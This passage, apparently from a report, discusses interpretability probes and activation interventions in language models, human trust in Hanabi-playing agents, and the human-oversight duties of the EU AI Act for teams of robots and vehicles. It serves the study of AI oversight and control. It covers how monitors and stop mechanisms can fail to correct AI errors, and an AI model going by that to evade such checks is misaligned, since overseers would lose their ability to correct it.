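Even if researchers supplied the missing knowledge, operators might not be able to use it to fix errors. The evidence comes from language models, a different kind of system. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. One model detected only 65 of the hazards, even though a linear probe of its activations ranked a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

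Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal activations. The concept-based method used the other model, and its results cover only cases written by a physician.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing readable concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
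| Patching activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Strong shift along a direction linked to correct detections | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method still left about three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. But the gap between what the model represents and what it does may be smaller than the probe suggests. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

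The result suggests that being able to read a representation doesn't always let operators control the system. It doesn't undermine the argument from opacity, which requires operators to know enough to predict the network's behaviour, not to repair it. An operator who can detect a likely error can still call someone or stop the system. Interventions also work better in some systems than in others. For example, editing learned features put quadrotors into formation.

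*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A convincing but unfaithful explanation of a policy may lead an operator to trust a team of agents more than they would if they knew they didn't understand the policy.

### What makes people trust an artificial teammate

People's trust in a partner doesn't closely follow the team's score. In their 2021 study, Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer a learned Hanabi partner to a rule-based one. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with an agent trained by other-play to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The order varied, and participants didn't know which partner was which.

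The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But in direct comparisons, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood; the exception was mental workload. Some participants said the learned agent demanded little effort because they had given up on working with it. One participant complained that it threw away cards after receiving hints about them.

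The 19 participants who rated themselves as more experienced judged the learned agent more harshly than the other 10 did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Three people gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they had reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

This could be under-trust or sensible caution. Three games are little evidence of a partner's long-run score, and someone who understands a partner's play can better predict what it will do next. Finding no significant difference among 29 people also doesn't prove the partners were equally good.

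In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two partners, drawn from a pool of eight. Players rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly for teamwork. The researchers describe this as consistent with their earlier study, but that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. A difference in players' experience could explain the change, since the less experienced players in 2021 rated the two partners about equally.

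People gave agents trained by off-belief learning some of the highest ratings, so they don't dislike learned partners in general. The agents' limited use of conventions may make their play easier for a stranger to follow. People's scores with an agent correlated only weakly with their ratings of it as a teammate (r = 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that played at random).

Visible mistakes seemed to matter more than their frequency would suggest. Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating is 9 points, or 26%, lower when an agent discards a card known to be playable one percentage point more often. But in tests with other AI agents, every agent except the random one did this at most 0.5% of the time, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. It is also a correlation, so it can't show that the discards caused the low ratings.

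Neither study let participants choose when to rely on their partner, so neither measured over-trust directly. Over-trust seems most likely when failures are rare, because a supervisor who has watched thousands of successful episodes may stop paying attention and miss a collision that follows a change of partner. Under-trust is also a problem, because people may ignore a useful partner or switch it off. Explanations don't reliably correct either error. In one of the policy-summary studies described earlier, people answered more questions correctly but did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy.

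*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) validates two questionnaires for measuring these attitudes, using data from 409 people. In one of its experiments, 94 participants played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, so the agents can be compared directly with human partners.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets transparency and oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must also come with clear instructions (European Commission, *Article 13*).

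Human oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

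These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU published an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

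Many warehouse robots may fall outside these articles. The amending law moved machinery to a part of the Act where, according to the French organisation Eurogip, the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A program that only optimises performance no longer counts as a safety component, but Orrick notes that one whose failure would endanger people still does.

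On a plain reading, neither article requires anyone to know a policy's algorithm. Basu and colleagues argue that such rules assume interpretability lets people correct errors, but overseers can override or stop a system without changing its network. Understanding a cooperative team's limitations is the more demanding duty, because they include limits on which partners it can work with.

Article 14 refers to a single "system" and doesn't mention groups of interacting agents. If one company supplies a whole team, regulators could treat the team as one system and apply the requirements to its joint behaviour. If several companies supply the agents, each agent might meet the requirements separately even though the team as a whole doesn't.

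Overriding or stopping a robot is also harder when it is part of a team. Overriding one robot makes it an unfamiliar partner for the others, and a robot that stops in a doorway may be safe itself but block its teammates' way out. Designers would have to test how the team responds to both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses compliance tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. It would take an experiment to show whether a supervisor notices a coordination failure in time to press the team's stop button, because a checklist could only confirm that the button exists.

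### A warehouse team and an open road network

How much understanding people need depends on how much of the setting someone controls. Compare a fixed team of robots in a closed warehouse with self-driving vehicles from several companies on public roads:

| | Fixed warehouse team | Open road network |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | The operator chooses them and can freeze their software. | They include other companies' vehicles and human drivers, and change constantly. |
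| **Conditions** | The operator can restrict them and record changes. | No one can list all the combinations of weather, roadworks and behaviour. |
| **Testing** | Testers can run the exact team in the actual building. | Testers can cover only a small share of the possible groups. |
| **Stopping** | One button can stop the whole floor. | Each vehicle must stop safely while the others keep moving. |

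The warehouse operator can rely mostly on testing, restrictions and a safe way to stop. Understanding the policy would still help to diagnose failures and decide which changes require new tests, but the operator could make up for not understanding it by retesting the whole team after every change.

This approach fails on the road. If six companies each have four software versions in use, four vehicles at a junction could form 17,550 combinations of versions, even ignoring the vehicles' positions. One new version would add 2,925 more. Human drivers, cyclists and weather would multiply the number of cases further.

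Road users therefore need shared rules that each vehicle can follow without knowing its partners' software, such as who has priority at a junction and how to signal a stop. Companies would need evidence that their vehicles follow these rules with unfamiliar partners, including partners that break them. They would also need to know whether their vehicles rely on private conventions. A fleet might learn that slowing slightly means "you go first". This convention could work well among its own vehicles but cause a crash when another company's car slows for a different reason.
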